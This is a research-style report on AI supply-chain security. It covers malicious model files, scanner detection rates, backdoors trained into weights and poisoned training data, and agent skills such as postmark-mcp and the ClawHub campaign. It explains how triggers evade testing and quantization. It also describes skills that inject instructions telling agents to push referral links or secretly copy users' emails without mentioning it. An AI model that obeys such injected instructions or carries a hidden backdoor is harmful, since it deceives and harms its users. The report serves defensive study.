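At least one skill registry holds a deleted name for 90 days and then releases it. An attacker can work out which day a popular skill's name will become free and register it before anyone else. The new owner may be able to publish under an old version number. Many skill installers record a name and version but no hash of the files, so a user who asks for the same version again could receive different instructions. PyPI prevents this substitution by refusing any filename it has accepted before, even if the project has been deleted and recreated.

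Registries also have to choose whether to redirect requests for a project's old name. According to GitHub's *renaming a repository*, the site redirects visitors from a repository's old name until its owner reuses that name. The exception is actions, which are reusable steps in automated builds. A build that calls an action under its old name fails with an error. This is inconvenient, but it forces a developer to look at the new location before running code from it. A model hub could also return an error instead of redirecting when a renamed model includes code.

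### Announcing the end and choosing a successor

Maintainers have several ways to announce that they have stopped maintaining a project. On npm, they can mark a package as deprecated, which prints a message during installation. PyPI has let them mark a project as archived since January 2025. On Hugging Face, an owner can place a link to a newer version at the top of a model's page, but a program that loads the model never displays that page. Most users would see the link only if the loading library printed it.

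A notice may also attract attackers, since it identifies a project that nobody is watching. The added risk is probably small, because attackers can already find such projects themselves. Zahan and colleagues used only public package data and a domain registrar's website to find 15 domains that might have given an attacker access to 899 packages. Users rarely search this way, so a notice helps them more than it helps attackers.

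Some registries will transfer an abandoned project's name to a new maintainer. Under PyPI's policy, PEP 541, a project is abandoned if its owner can't be reached, has published nothing for a year and shows no activity on the project's home page. PyPI tries to contact the owner at least three times over six weeks. The applicant must also have tried to contact the owner, must show improvements made in a fork of the project, and must explain why publishing the fork under another name would not be enough.

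GitLab's *Name Squatting Policy* sets a weaker test for account names. Staff try to contact the current holder, but an account with projects no longer counts as in use after two years without activity. That rule would work poorly for a model hub, because the owner of a heavily used model may have no reason to update it for two years. The number of people who still load the model better indicates whether a transfer is dangerous.

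PEP 541 makes a careless transfer less likely, but it applies only when the owner can't be reached. Tarr and Collin could both be reached, and they chose their own successors. Even if PyPI had applied the policy's other tests to XZ Utils, Jia Tan could have shown a long list of genuine improvements.

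## What a compromised model can do to its users

Someone who steals a model publisher's login, or registers the name of a deleted account, can upload new files under a name that other people's programs already load. The files may contain code that runs on the user's computer during loading, much like malware in a package. Or they may contain only weights, trained to make the model behave badly in particular circumstances. Scanners can find some of the harmful code, but harmful behaviour trained into the weights is much harder to detect. That behaviour has no effect until a person or program acts on the model's output.

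### How a saved model can run code

For years, Python developers saved most models with pickle, the language's built-in way of storing objects in a file. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python loads the file by carrying them out in order. An instruction can call a function by name, with arguments also stored in the file. Legitimate model files need this, for example to call the PyTorch function that rebuilds a tensor (a block of numbers). But the format doesn't limit which functions a file can call, so an attacker can choose one that runs a system command. The command runs before the program receives the finished model, so inspecting the model after loading it can't prevent the attack.

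Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to remove this danger. A safetensors file contains a list of tensors, with their names, shapes and positions, followed by the numbers themselves. The loader only copies these numbers into memory and runs no instructions from the file. PyTorch's `weights_only` setting partly protects users who load older pickle files by accepting only tensors and simple data types. It has been on by default since version 2.6, released in January 2025.

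To run a model, a program needs the network's design as well as its weights. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) points out that weights-only formats shift the user's trust to whoever supplies that design. A common design usually comes from an established library such as Transformers, but a new one often comes as Python code in the model's own repository, so the user is again running a stranger's code.

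### Repository code and configuration files

Siddiq and colleagues found custom code of this kind in 36,697 Hugging Face repositories, about 1.7% of the hub's models. Most of these models were for generating text. Some Python files in a repository never run during loading, so the researchers traced which ones the loading process could reach. Across five hubs, they found 67,009 such files out of 128,487.

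The researchers then ran general security tools on those files and found plenty of careless code but no clear evidence of malware. One tool, Bandit, flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories, but 78% of its findings were about `assert`, a common and mostly harmless statement. A malware-signature tool flagged 7.0%, and 83% of its matches were for a 3D graphics format. Hugging Face relies on scanners that mainly examine saved model files. Siddiq and colleagues ran four such scanners on the same repositories and found nothing in the code that would run when a model was loaded. None of the five hubs isolated custom code from the rest of the user's machine.

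A configuration file can make the loader run code, even though it usually contains plain data in a text format such as JSON. The loader has to turn the names in that text into Python objects, and an attacker can exploit this step if the loader doesn't restrict the names strictly enough. Digregorio and colleagues studied two tools that save complete models this way and advertise safer loading: the deep-learning library Keras, and Skops, which saves scikit-learn models. They found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a crafted model run code. Four came from the handling of JSON and two from continued support for older formats.

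The maintainers fixed all six, but a fix protects only people who install it. After Keras released its first fix, versions from 2023 still had more downloads than most newer versions. Google's security team told the researchers, "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code."

Several weeks after the flaws became public, the researchers also uploaded a test file for each one to Hugging Face, with the company's permission. The site labelled three files "Unsafe" and two "Safe", although none of its scanners supported the format of those two. One scan never finished. In a survey of 53 people who had loaded or shared models, 39 said they would feel more comfortable using a hub that scans its files. The sample is small and not representative, but a "Safe" label on a file that no scanner could read is likely to mislead people who feel this way.

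### How many malicious models scanners catch

In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) looked for malicious models by running them. Their tool, ModelShield, loads and uses each model while recording what it does to the computer, such as opening files or network connections. They tested 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026 and found 41 malicious ones. All 41 were on Hugging Face, about one in every 2,600 models tested there.

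Ali and Case classify only two of the 41 as real-world malware, which suggests that most of the others were tests or demonstrations. One of the two gave an attacker remote control of the user's machine. It was downloaded 108 times in three days, and none of Hugging Face's scanners detected it in that time.

The researchers ran four file scanners on the same 41 models. They also compared the tools on an older collection of 84 malicious and 252 harmless files.

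| Tool | Caught, of the 41 malicious models | Caught, of 84 older malicious files | Wrongly flagged, of 252 harmless files |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 | 75 | 16 |
| PickleScan | 23 | 79 | 16 |
| Fickling | 33 | 2 | 252 |
| ModelAudit | 38 | 82 | 91 |
| ModelShield | 41 | 47 | 0 |

ModelShield's perfect score in the first column means little, since the 41 models there are the ones it found. Its low score in the second is less bad than it looks, because 23 of the 37 files it missed ran but did nothing harmful. Most of those 23 only printed a message. Other missed files needed Windows or a software package that the test machine lacked. Fickling did badly on the older collection because it couldn't read many of the files.

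To get a better idea of what all the tools miss, Ali and Case ran the file scanners on 10,000 of the models and inspected the 565 that at least one scanner flagged. Eight were malicious, and ModelShield had caught five of the eight. A company that blocked every flagged model would reject about 70 harmless models for each malicious one, and its developers would soon look for ways around the block.

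Ali and Case kept scanning Hugging Face until 19 August and found 105 more malicious models among 224,164, a slightly higher rate than before. These rates count a new upload with no users the same as a famous model. Most downloads are of a few well-known models, so the chance that a given download is malicious is probably far lower than one in 2,000. That chance would rise quickly if an attacker took over the account behind a popular model.

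### Where flagged models end up

Nguyen and colleagues followed 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged as unsafe by January 2026. A flag means that a model broke one of the scanner's rules, for instance because loading it could run code, not that anyone has found malware in it. Ali and Case's test of 10,000 models suggests that most of the 16,977 are harmless, but it used other scanners, so the proportions may differ.

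| Where flagged models turned up | Flagged models involved | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 places in 5,040 repositories |
| Software packages built from that code | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Fine-tuned derivatives | 136 (0.8%) | 419 models |
| Applications hosted by Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

The most frequently referenced model, a tiny one that Hugging Face made for testing, accounts for 976 of the 21,313 references, mostly in automated tests. The totals therefore overstate how much working software uses a dangerous model, but they also leave out private code and any program that builds the model's name while running.

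Nguyen and colleagues studied how developers use flagged models by extracting 195 recurring patterns from 1,156 non-test Python files in 817 repositories. Most of the code passed the model's name directly to a loading function or stored it in a variable first. Some of it checked a condition before loading, but only to choose between models or to see whether a copy was already on the machine. None of the patterns checked the model's origin or compared the file with a known hash.

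The researchers also found that the code loaded the model in a way that would expose its particular weakness in 553 of 554 cases. In 272 of them, the developer had used a function that the researchers class as having no safeguard against unsafe pickle files. In another 261, the function had a safeguard, but the developer had left it out or switched it off. This probably overstates the danger for up-to-date systems, since recent versions of PyTorch turn on the `weights_only` protection by default. In 48 cases, though, the developer had explicitly allowed code from the model's repository to run.

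### Behaviour hidden in the weights

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make the responses in the new training examples more likely. Suppose the examples pair ordinary requests with ordinary responses, but pair any request containing a certain rare phrase with a harmful response. The model can fit all the examples only by making its response depend on the phrase, so it tends to learn this dependence. Researchers call the phrase a trigger and the conditional behaviour a backdoor. A trigger can also be a date, a topic or a type of task.

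An ordinary test won't reveal the backdoor unless it includes the trigger. If one in a million possible prompts would activate the backdoor, a test with 10,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of including one. Even then, the tester would see a single odd answer among 10,000, and language models give odd answers for many other reasons.

Scanning the files doesn't help either. Scanners look for malicious code, but a backdoor changes only the values of weights that every model of the same design has, and none of those values is suspicious in itself. Converting the model to safetensors copies the weights exactly, so the backdoor remains. A digital signature could confirm who published the weights but not how the model behaves.

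A backdoored model can only produce output, unlike pickle malware, which can read a user's files. The harm therefore depends on what people and programs do with that output. A spam filter could let through any message that contains the trigger. A coding model could add a security flaw to the programs it writes for one company, and the flaw would look like an ordinary mistake.

### Poisoned training data

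The publisher of a backdoored model may not know about the backdoor. Many people fine-tune models on data they didn't collect, so an attacker can supply harmful examples and wait for others to train on them. Screening the data should catch crude attempts, such as examples that openly recommend crime.

*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a stress test at Anthropic. Researchers told a Claude model to write training data that would pass an automated screen and still make a small research model misaligned, meaning broadly inclined to harmful behaviour. The screen resembled one Anthropic uses on its own training data. Claude could practise against it and succeeded after enough attempts.

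The researchers deliberately made the test favour the attacker. A real attacker would rarely have unlimited access to a company's screening tool, and Anthropic has other defences. A volunteer who fine-tunes models at home is easier to attack, because the attacker can download any screening tool the volunteer can and practise against it.

Testing a dataset by training a model on it can also give false reassurance. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on examples that were designed to pass on a trait and all contained the same trigger. In one experiment, the trait was answering in German and the trigger was the name Michael. A model trained only on these examples never answered in German. A model trained on these examples plus a large number of clean examples of the same task, without the name, answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt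 mentioned Michael and never otherwise.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. Let a be the part of the trait that the model associates with the task and b the part that it associates with the trigger. In the poisoned examples the task and the trigger always appear together, so training only requires that

a + b = 1.

Many combinations satisfy this, and the researchers argue that training tends to put most of the weight on a. The model then shows little of the trait on other subjects, even with the trigger. The clean examples contain the task without the trait, which pushes a towards 0 and therefore b towards 1. The trigger then works on any subject.

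The effect was weaker for harmful behaviour. A model trained only on examples of cheating at tasks gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time when the trigger was present, about the same as before training. With clean examples added to the training data, the rate rose to 15.7% when the trigger was present and hardly changed when it was absent. The trigger was an unusual instruction about how to approach the task, which ordinary users would be unlikely to type by accident. The language models in the study had at most about eight billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to much larger ones. Even so, the results give developers a reason to test the model trained on the full data mixture, using prompts that resemble each part of it.

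### What derivatives inherit

Malicious code in a pickle file doesn't usually spread to models fine-tuned from the original. Someone who fine-tunes the model runs the code on their own machine when they load the file, but saving the result writes a new file that normally doesn't contain it. Malicious Python code in the repository is more likely to spread, because the fine-tuned model needs the same network design and its publisher may copy the code with the other files.

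Derivatives also tend to keep the parent's file format. Of the 24 models derived from lxyuan/distilbert-student, the flagged sentiment classifier, only four had switched to safetensors. A scanner had flagged 43 of the 419 derivatives in Nguyen and colleagues' study, and many of the others may never have been scanned. The 419 derivatives had 22,963 downloads in total, or about 55 each, so any dangerous ones would have affected few people.

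Backdoors in the weights can spread further, since a derivative starts out with its parent's weights. Whether the backdoor survives depends on what the new publisher does to them:

- **Further fine-tuning** may leave a backdoor in place if the new examples never include the trigger, because nothing in them penalises the behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour persisted through several kinds of safety training, most strongly in the largest models. Other training data might have removed it, but a publisher who doesn't know the trigger can't easily check.
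- **Merging** weakens a change that is present in only one of the merged models. In *BadMerging* (2024), Zhang and colleagues found that existing backdoors in image models mostly failed to survive this, while one designed with merging in mind did survive.
- **Quantization**, or compression to lower precision, can't be relied on to remove a backdoor. It can even expose one. Egashira and colleagues demonstrated in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) that a model can behave normally at full precision and harmfully once someone has compressed it. Tests of the original are therefore not enough to clear the converted copies that many people download.

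### Has anyone used a backdoored public model?

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker harming users through a backdoor in a public model's weights. The nearest well-known example is a 2023 demonstration in which the company Mithril Security edited an open model to give a false answer about the first Moon landing. The company uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name resembling that of the real developer, EleutherAI. The edited model performed almost as well as the original on a standard test.

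The lack of cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried. Ali and Case's tool monitors what a model does to the computer, so it would not detect a harmful answer. Protect AI's database has a "backdoor" category, but it covers hidden changes to a network's structure, not behaviour learned in training. Victims would also have trouble recognising an attack, because they would see only a wrong answer or faulty code.

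Still, real attacks of this kind may well be rare, because attackers who want passwords or cryptocurrency have easier methods, such as the script in the fake OpenAI repository. A backdoor would suit an attacker who wants to influence a particular organisation's decisions or software over a long period, and that attacker would want to keep it secret.

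## What a compromised agent tool or skill can do

An agent acts on its model's output, so an attacker can misuse the agent without tampering with the model. The attacker needs to control only some of the text the model reads or a program it can run, and a compromised agent tool offers both.

### How tools and skills load

An agent keeps a short description of each installed skill and connected tool in the model's prompt, so the model reads text written by their publishers even in sessions that never use those skills or tools. When the model calls a tool on an MCP server, the agent adds the server's response to the model's context. When a request matches a skill, the model reads the skill's full instructions, and if they call for a script or command, the agent runs it on the user's machine.

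A skill's script runs with whatever permissions the user has given the agent. In OpenClaw, this gives the skill access to a command line, the user's files, stored credentials, email and chat accounts, and a memory that lasts between sessions, according to the security company Snyk (2026). Many agents ask before running a command, but a user who approves all commands for a session to avoid interruptions approves them for every installed skill. Unlike a local MCP server, a remote one can't read the user's files directly, but it receives everything the agent sends it and often holds a token for one of the user's accounts.

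A skill's instructions enter the same stream of text as the user's requests, and models can't reliably keep the two apart. The instructions can change how the agent uses its other tools, and they may stay in the conversation after the skill has finished its task. A software package can also abuse its permissions, but its README has no effect on the program that uses it.

Unit 42 found a ClawHub skill, money-radar, that steered an agent's financial recommendations without any malware. The skill offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. Its instructions told the agent to fetch a product list from the publisher's website before answering any financial question, and to always use the referral links in that list. The user saw what looked like the agent's own recommendation, and the publisher could change the products at any time.

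Skills also carry the older risks of packages, often from several package managers at once. A skill that turns spreadsheets into illustrated reports might install a library from PyPI, a charting package from npm and a font tool through Homebrew, a package manager popular on Macs. Each brings its own dependencies and maintainers. A user who has blocked install scripts in npm is still exposed to code that runs when a PyPI package is built, and a registry that has checked only the skill's folder hasn't checked any of these packages.

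### An update that asks for a new secret

Suppose Maya installs plant-diary, an invented skill that keeps notes on her houseplants. A month later its author releases an update.

| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Record each watering in a file | The same, and email a reminder when a plant is due |
| Scripts | None | One, which sends the email |
| Secrets requested | None | Maya's email password |

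The author is honest and only wanted to add reminders, but the version Maya approved had no use for her password. Some loaders install updates automatically and apply a user's earlier approval to any new version with the same name, whatever it asks for. Maya's agent may then give plant-diary her password without asking her. If somebody later steals the author's account, they could publish a version 1.2 that reads her mail.

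A safer loader would compare the two versions and prompt Maya to approve the newly requested secret. She could refuse and stay on version 1.0. However, the prompt helps only if the loader also withholds secrets that a skill hasn't requested. If any script can read the file that holds the password, a dishonest author can take the password without listing it in the skill's requests.

### The postmark-mcp case

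Postmark is a service that sends email for other companies. In 2025 someone with no connection to Postmark published an MCP server named postmark-mcp on npm, using code that Postmark had released on GitHub. The server let an agent send email through a Postmark account, and the first 15 versions did only that. Version 1.0.16, released that September, also sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the publisher controlled.

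The tool still worked, and neither the user nor the model could have detected the change by rereading its name and description. The publisher deleted the package from npm after the security company Koi exposed it, but deletion doesn't remove copies that people have already installed.

Koi estimated that about 300 organisations used the server and that it leaked 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. Koi based this on about 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that one in five led to active use. Many of those downloads may have been automatic, so the number of users may be much lower. No organisation appears to have publicly confirmed that its emails were leaked this way.

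The publisher was the attacker in this case, so nobody had to steal an account. Someone who stole an honest publisher's login could make the same small change to a tool with many more users.

### A search through 98,380 skills

In *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched two registries, SkillsMP and skills.rest, in January 2026. They found 4,287 candidates by looking for suspicious patterns in each skill's scripts and instructions, using a language model to help read the instructions. They ran each candidate in an isolated container containing fake credentials and recorded what it did, for up to a minute at a time. In 762 cases they saw something suspicious, such as an undocumented network connection. Two researchers independently reviewed these cases and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection.

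Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools whose work looks alarming, such as password managers and security testing programs. Stopping at the first step would have overstated the number of malicious skills by a factor of about 27.

The method also misses some attacks. The researchers checked 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates by hand and judged 1.9% to be attacks that needed several sessions to unfold. At that rate, the full set of candidates would include about 80 such attacks. Another 93.2% of the sample contained code that had not activated within the minute. Liu and colleagues therefore call 157 a lower bound. Dormant code isn't necessarily harmful, so the true number could be anywhere from slightly to many times higher.

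Some of the 157 skills may not be malicious. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (2026) describes an attempt to reuse MaliciousAgentSkillsBench, which appears to be the dataset from this study. The researchers could retrieve only 56 of the skills listed as malicious, because most of the source repositories had disappeared. They set aside 12 of the 56 as possibly mislabelled after running and reading them. The error rate for the full list is probably lower than 12 in 56, since owners and hosts are more likely to have left harmless skills online.

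Liu and colleagues count 632 "vulnerabilities" in the 157 skills, about four each. The word usually means an accidental flaw, but they use it for deliberate acts such as collecting credentials or overriding the user's instructions. They found 84.2% of these in `SKILL.md` files and only 8.5% in program code. One skill contained plain-language instructions for the agent to copy outgoing emails to an outsider and not mention it; postmark-mcp used code to do the same thing.

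One actor produced 85 of the 157 skills (54.1%). Each posed as a tool for a different brand, and all 85 shared 26 identical lines, including a promise that the user's credentials would never leave the machine. Averages for the whole set therefore mostly reflect one template. The other 72 skills give a better idea of how varied the attacks are, but they are a small sample.

Researchers may have made some of the others. Liu and colleagues describe a copy of a presentation skill with three added lines that made the agent upload the user's file to an outside server. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) seems to describe the same skill. The server's address contains "skillject", the name of an academic project on this kind of attack, so the skill was probably a demonstration.

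### The ClawHub campaign

The largest known attack on a skill registry began on 31 January 2026, when seven accounts started uploading 386 malicious skills to ClawHub. That figure comes from *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy. The skills posed as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube tools and automatic updaters, and 29 used variations on ClawHub's name. According to their documentation, users first had to install another program, which was malware that stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

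Published totals for the campaign differ by a factor of more than three.

| Source | Malicious | What it examined |
|---|---|---|
| Koi, start of February | 341 skills | All 2,857 skills then on ClawHub |
| Antiy, 5 February | 1,184 packages | ClawHub's upload history |
| Koi, 16 February | 824 skills | A registry that had grown past 10,700 skills |
| Zhao and colleagues | 627 skills | 66,157 skills collected on 20 April |

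Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) attributes 335 of the 341 malicious skills to one campaign. The 341 made up 12% of the registry, but the registry was small and had just received a mass upload, so that share is weak evidence of the risk in a normal month.

Most of the gap between 341 and 1,184 is probably due to counting different units. Antiy attributes 677 packages to an account named hightower6eu but lists 354 skills for that account in its own timeline. Zhao and colleagues also found 354 skills from that account, and 198 from a second account to which Antiy attributes 390 packages. Antiy's total for the two accounts is 1.93 times Zhao and colleagues' total, as expected if Antiy counted several versions of each skill. Dividing 1,184 by 1.93 gives about 610 skills, close to Zhao and colleagues' 627. Legitimate skills also tend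 to have multiple uploads. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) found 187,423 uploaded items for 67,478 current skills at the end of May.

The rest of the gap is mostly due to timing, because attackers kept uploading after Koi's first audit. Koi's later total of 824 is harder to explain. Koi may have counted skills that ClawHub had already deleted, or used a broader definition of malicious. Roughly 600 to 800 malicious skills seems a reasonable estimate for the first months of 2026, most of them from two accounts.

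*Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, November 2026) reports on research by the security company Acronis. The two main accounts in the winter campaign had 552 malicious skills between them, so the headline may largely describe the same attack and isn't good evidence of a second wave.

### Malicious, careless or merely powerful

In February, Snyk audited 3,984 skills from ClawHub and skills.sh and found at least one security issue in 1,467 of them (36.8%) and at least one critical issue in 534 (13.4%). Its staff confirmed 76 malicious payloads by hand (1.9%). The headline of Snyk's own post refers to "1467 Malicious Payloads", but 1,467 is the number of skills with any security issue.

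Many of the 1,467 flagged skills are ordinary ones with a risky feature. For example, Snyk flags skills that read web pages written by strangers, because a page might contain instructions aimed at the agent. A skill that summarises news has to read such pages. Snyk also flags direct access to a bank account, which a budgeting skill may need.

The researchers acknowledge that 76 is an undercount, and Koi found 341 malicious skills on ClawHub at about the same time. The audit's first post reported exposed passwords or keys in 10.9% of ClawHub skills. In *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, a later account of the same audit, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues put the rate at 0.7%, or 34 skills.

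Snyk says its detectors for critical issues caught 90–100% of the confirmed malicious skills. But staff had confirmed those skills from among the ones the scanners flagged, so a high rate was almost guaranteed. The detectors also raised no critical alarms on the 100 most used skills at skills.sh. That result is more informative, though popular skills are probably easier to clear than obscure ones.

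Even broader measures count skills by what they might be able to do. Xiong and Zhang found signs of privileged actions, such as running commands or using the network, in 85% of the ClawHub skills they could read. That is roughly what one would expect from software meant to let an agent act, and it doesn't show that 85% are dangerous.

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (2025) scanned 1,899 open-source MCP servers and reported general security flaws in 7.2% and signs of harmful tool descriptions in 5.5%. These scanner results don't establish that any publisher meant harm.

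An agent tool can expose private data through a bug, without any attack. In June 2025 the work-management company Asana took its MCP server offline after finding a flaw that could show one customer's data to another, potentially affecting about 1,000 customers. Asana is a large company with its own security staff. No attacker was involved, so reviewing publishers for bad intentions would not have prevented the problem.

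### How many people the attacks harmed

Nobody has published a reliable count of victims. Antiy found 60 malicious packages from one account still available on 5 February, with 14,285 downloads in total, or about 240 each. Some of these downloads must have come from researchers and automated systems, and the malware could run only if a user followed the fake setup instructions.

TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* (August 2026) reports a much larger figure, 1.7 million downloads, for one family of malicious skills found by the security company Zenity Labs. Attackers had copied existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. Some people may have downloaded only the earlier, harmless version, but anyone whose agent updated automatically could have received the malicious one without doing anything.

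A campaign called TrojanPony gives more direct evidence of harm. Since July 2026 an attacker has published "improved" copies of popular skills for coding agents that install a password stealer on Windows. In late November the security company AIR counted 487 public GitHub repositories with the malicious files, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026). Of these, 413 were forks (copies made on GitHub), so 487 is not a count of separate attacks. But 20 were real developers' repositories that the attacker had altered with a stolen GitHub token. At least one person had lost a credential, though possibly not through these skills.

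TrojanPony also shows the limits of removing an attacker's account. The original account had gone by November, but the copies remained.

### What the registries have changed

Before the campaign, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub. In early February the registry removed malicious skills by hand and let users report others. According to Antiy, ClawHub automatically hides a skill after three different users report it. ClawHub then began checking skills with VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus engines, and with its own scanner, ClawScan. The registry blocks downloads of skills that these checks label malicious. In June it added a scanner from NVIDIA.

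ClawHub also restricted use of its own brand names. The company Manifold Security had found 23 listings from outsiders under the prefixes `@OpenClaw/` and `@ClawHub/`, though it had no evidence that they contained malware. ClawHub tightened its rules on 17 June and removed all 23 within two days, according to DoNews' *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*, a machine-written news brief.

Removal works well once somebody has identified a skill as malicious. When Zhao and colleagues checked their 627 malicious skills on 15 July, only 23 were still identifiable in ClawHub's records, and ClawHub had labelled all 23 malicious or suspicious. At SkillsMP and skills.rest, which have fewer controls, maintainers removed 147 of Liu and colleagues' 157 skills within 30 days of hearing about them.

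Zhao and colleagues' result doesn't show how quickly ClawHub acted. Antiy reported that most of the campaign's skills were already gone by 5 February, yet the April collection contained hundreds of them. That collection may have included archived copies, in which case much of the apparent improvement between April and July had happened months earlier.

Finding new malicious skills is harder. Between February and May, Unit 42 found five that ClawHub had not blocked. Two used almost the same fake setup instructions as the winter campaign. ClawHub's automated audit had passed one of these two and given no verdict on the other. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 does not estimate how many others it missed among the tens of thousands of skills.

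Xiong and Zhang tested ClawHub's scanners more systematically. Three scanners had rated the same 61,990 listings and disagreed on 23,702 of them (38%). Two reviewers then judged a sample of 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. Of the skills the reviewers thought needed a closer look, the scanner based on a language model had flagged 61%, VirusTotal 25% and a rule-based scanner 22%. These skills included some that handled private data carelessly, so the 25% isn't VirusTotal's detection rate for malware. The sample came from only 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to an archive, so the rates may differ elsewhere on ClawHub.

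Attackers have also moved to parts of the site that these scanners don't cover. PolySwarm, a security company, reported that after the removals, attackers commented on ClawHub listings with fake troubleshooting advice that led to the same malware. Xiong and Zhang noticed that ClawHub later stopped displaying comments, but they don't give a reason for the change.

skills.sh now shows the results of three independent security audits beside a listing. One of the TrojanPony skills was still listed in late November with a pass from all three. This single failure doesn't show how often the audits fail, and no one appears to have published their error rates.

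An audit also covers only what the auditor saw. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a security company published a harmless skill that relied on instructions from a web page. The skill passed review, and the company then changed the page. A registry that records a hash of the skill's own files would not detect the change, because those files stay the same.

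The official MCP registry has done less about harmful behaviour. It checks namespaces but leaves security scanning to package registries and the directories that reuse its listings. The namespace check would not have stopped the publisher of postmark-mcp from listing the server under a personal GitHub name, or from adding the hidden copy to a later version. No one has published a count of the harmful servers that the registry's rules have kept out.

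## How far these failures are a matter of AI safety

Most of the attackers described so far wanted money or passwords and cared little whether a victim worked on AI. AI safety concerns serious harm from AI systems themselves, whether somebody misuses a system or it acts in ways its developers did not intend. A weak maintainer account could contribute to such harm in four ways. It could let an attacker steal from an AI developer, alter a widely used model, steer an agent through one of its tools, or corrupt the software that researchers use to test, monitor and study models.

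In the table, "documented" means attackers have done it, "demonstrated" means researchers have done it in a test, and "conjectured" means there is no well-known case of either.

| Route | Documented | Demonstrated in tests | Conjectured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft from AI developers | Credentials and private code | – | Weights of an unreleased model |
| Altered models in wide use | Malicious code in uploaded models | Hidden behaviour in weights; capture of a deleted account's name | Hidden behaviour that harms a popular model's users |
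| Agents steered by a tool | Theft of emails, passwords and cryptocurrency | Wording that makes agents prefer one skill to another | An agent led into harm on a large scale |
| Corrupted safety software | – | – | False test results or research findings |

### Theft, altered models and steered agents

Theft has the most evidence behind it. PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions, and the TanStack attackers stole some credentials from OpenAI's internal repositories. Stolen credentials become a safety matter if they give access to a model's weights, because a thief who has the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and train away its refusals. Weights are harder to steal than passwords, which fit into a single web request. A terabyte of weights takes over two hours to copy at one gigabit per second, and a company can watch for a transfer of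 that size. But the malware only has to steal a password, which the attacker can use later to try to copy the weights.

Each step of an attack using an altered model works in tests. Researchers have trained hidden behaviour into models, and the leaked tokens that Lasso found would have let anyone replace the files of well-known models. An attacker may not need to change the weights. Many models come with a template that adds text around each user's message before the model reads it. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through template files that still works if the publisher has signed only the weights. Signing the whole release and checking it each time the model runs prevents the attack.

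An altered model would do the most harm if it were general-purpose and widely used. Some of the most downloaded models from personal accounts do narrow jobs, such as finding faces in images, and their output can't do much damage outside that job. Accounts that hold converted copies of many laboratories' large models are a bigger worry. But even a narrow model can end up deep inside other software. Nguyen and colleagues traced the flagged sentiment classifier to activepieces, an automation program whose developers publish ready-to-run packages built from code that names the model.

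Attackers have already steered agents through their tools. One malicious skill told agents to copy outgoing emails to an outsider and not mention it. This would look to the user much like the misbehaviour that safety researchers worry about, because the agent works against the user and hides it. The cause is different, because the model is following an attacker's instructions rather than an aim of its own. Some defences apply to both, such as limiting what an agent can do without approval and having a separate system watch its actions. The known cases involve theft and unwanted advertising, but the same skill could do far more damage in an agent that runs a company's servers.

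### Who maintains safety software

No attack on safety software is well known, so the concern that it could be corrupted rests on how people maintain it. Maintenance differs a good deal among three widely used tools.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, created Inspect, a framework for testing language models. This gives Inspect steadier backing than most open-source projects, but the work is still concentrated among a few people. According to September 2025 data from Ecosyste.ms' *inspect-ai*, three accounts had opened 1,000 of the project's 1,613 pull requests (proposed changes), and two of the three seem to belong to the same person. Another 152 accounts had opened the rest. Two accounts could publish Inspect on PyPI, and Socket listed the same number for a December 2025 release.

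PyPI shows that the uploader of a May 2026 release did not use trusted publishing, which replaces stored tokens with short-lived credentials. The uploader therefore probably relied on a stored token, which a thief could use until someone revoked it.

Inspect also relies on many other people's work. UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) lists 41 direct dependencies, only one of which has an upper limit on its version. A fresh installation without a lock file will normally take the newest release of nearly all the others. The institute published ten versions of Inspect itself that September, so one more would hardly have looked unusual. pepy.tech's *inspect-ai* reports about 3.7 million downloads in 30 days, many probably by automated builds. The most downloaded version over the latest quarter dated from April and had only 6.2% of downloads. Many users evidently stay on older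 versions, so a single bad release would miss them.

The Language Model Evaluation Harness comes from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that relies on grants and donations. The harness runs standard benchmarks on language models, and Hugging Face used it for its Open LLM Leaderboard. The PyPI page *Language Model Evaluation Harness* shows that a GitHub build uploaded a preview of version 0.5 through trusted publishing, with a provenance attestation. This method leaves no stored PyPI token for an attacker to steal, but anyone who could change the source code and start that build could publish a release.

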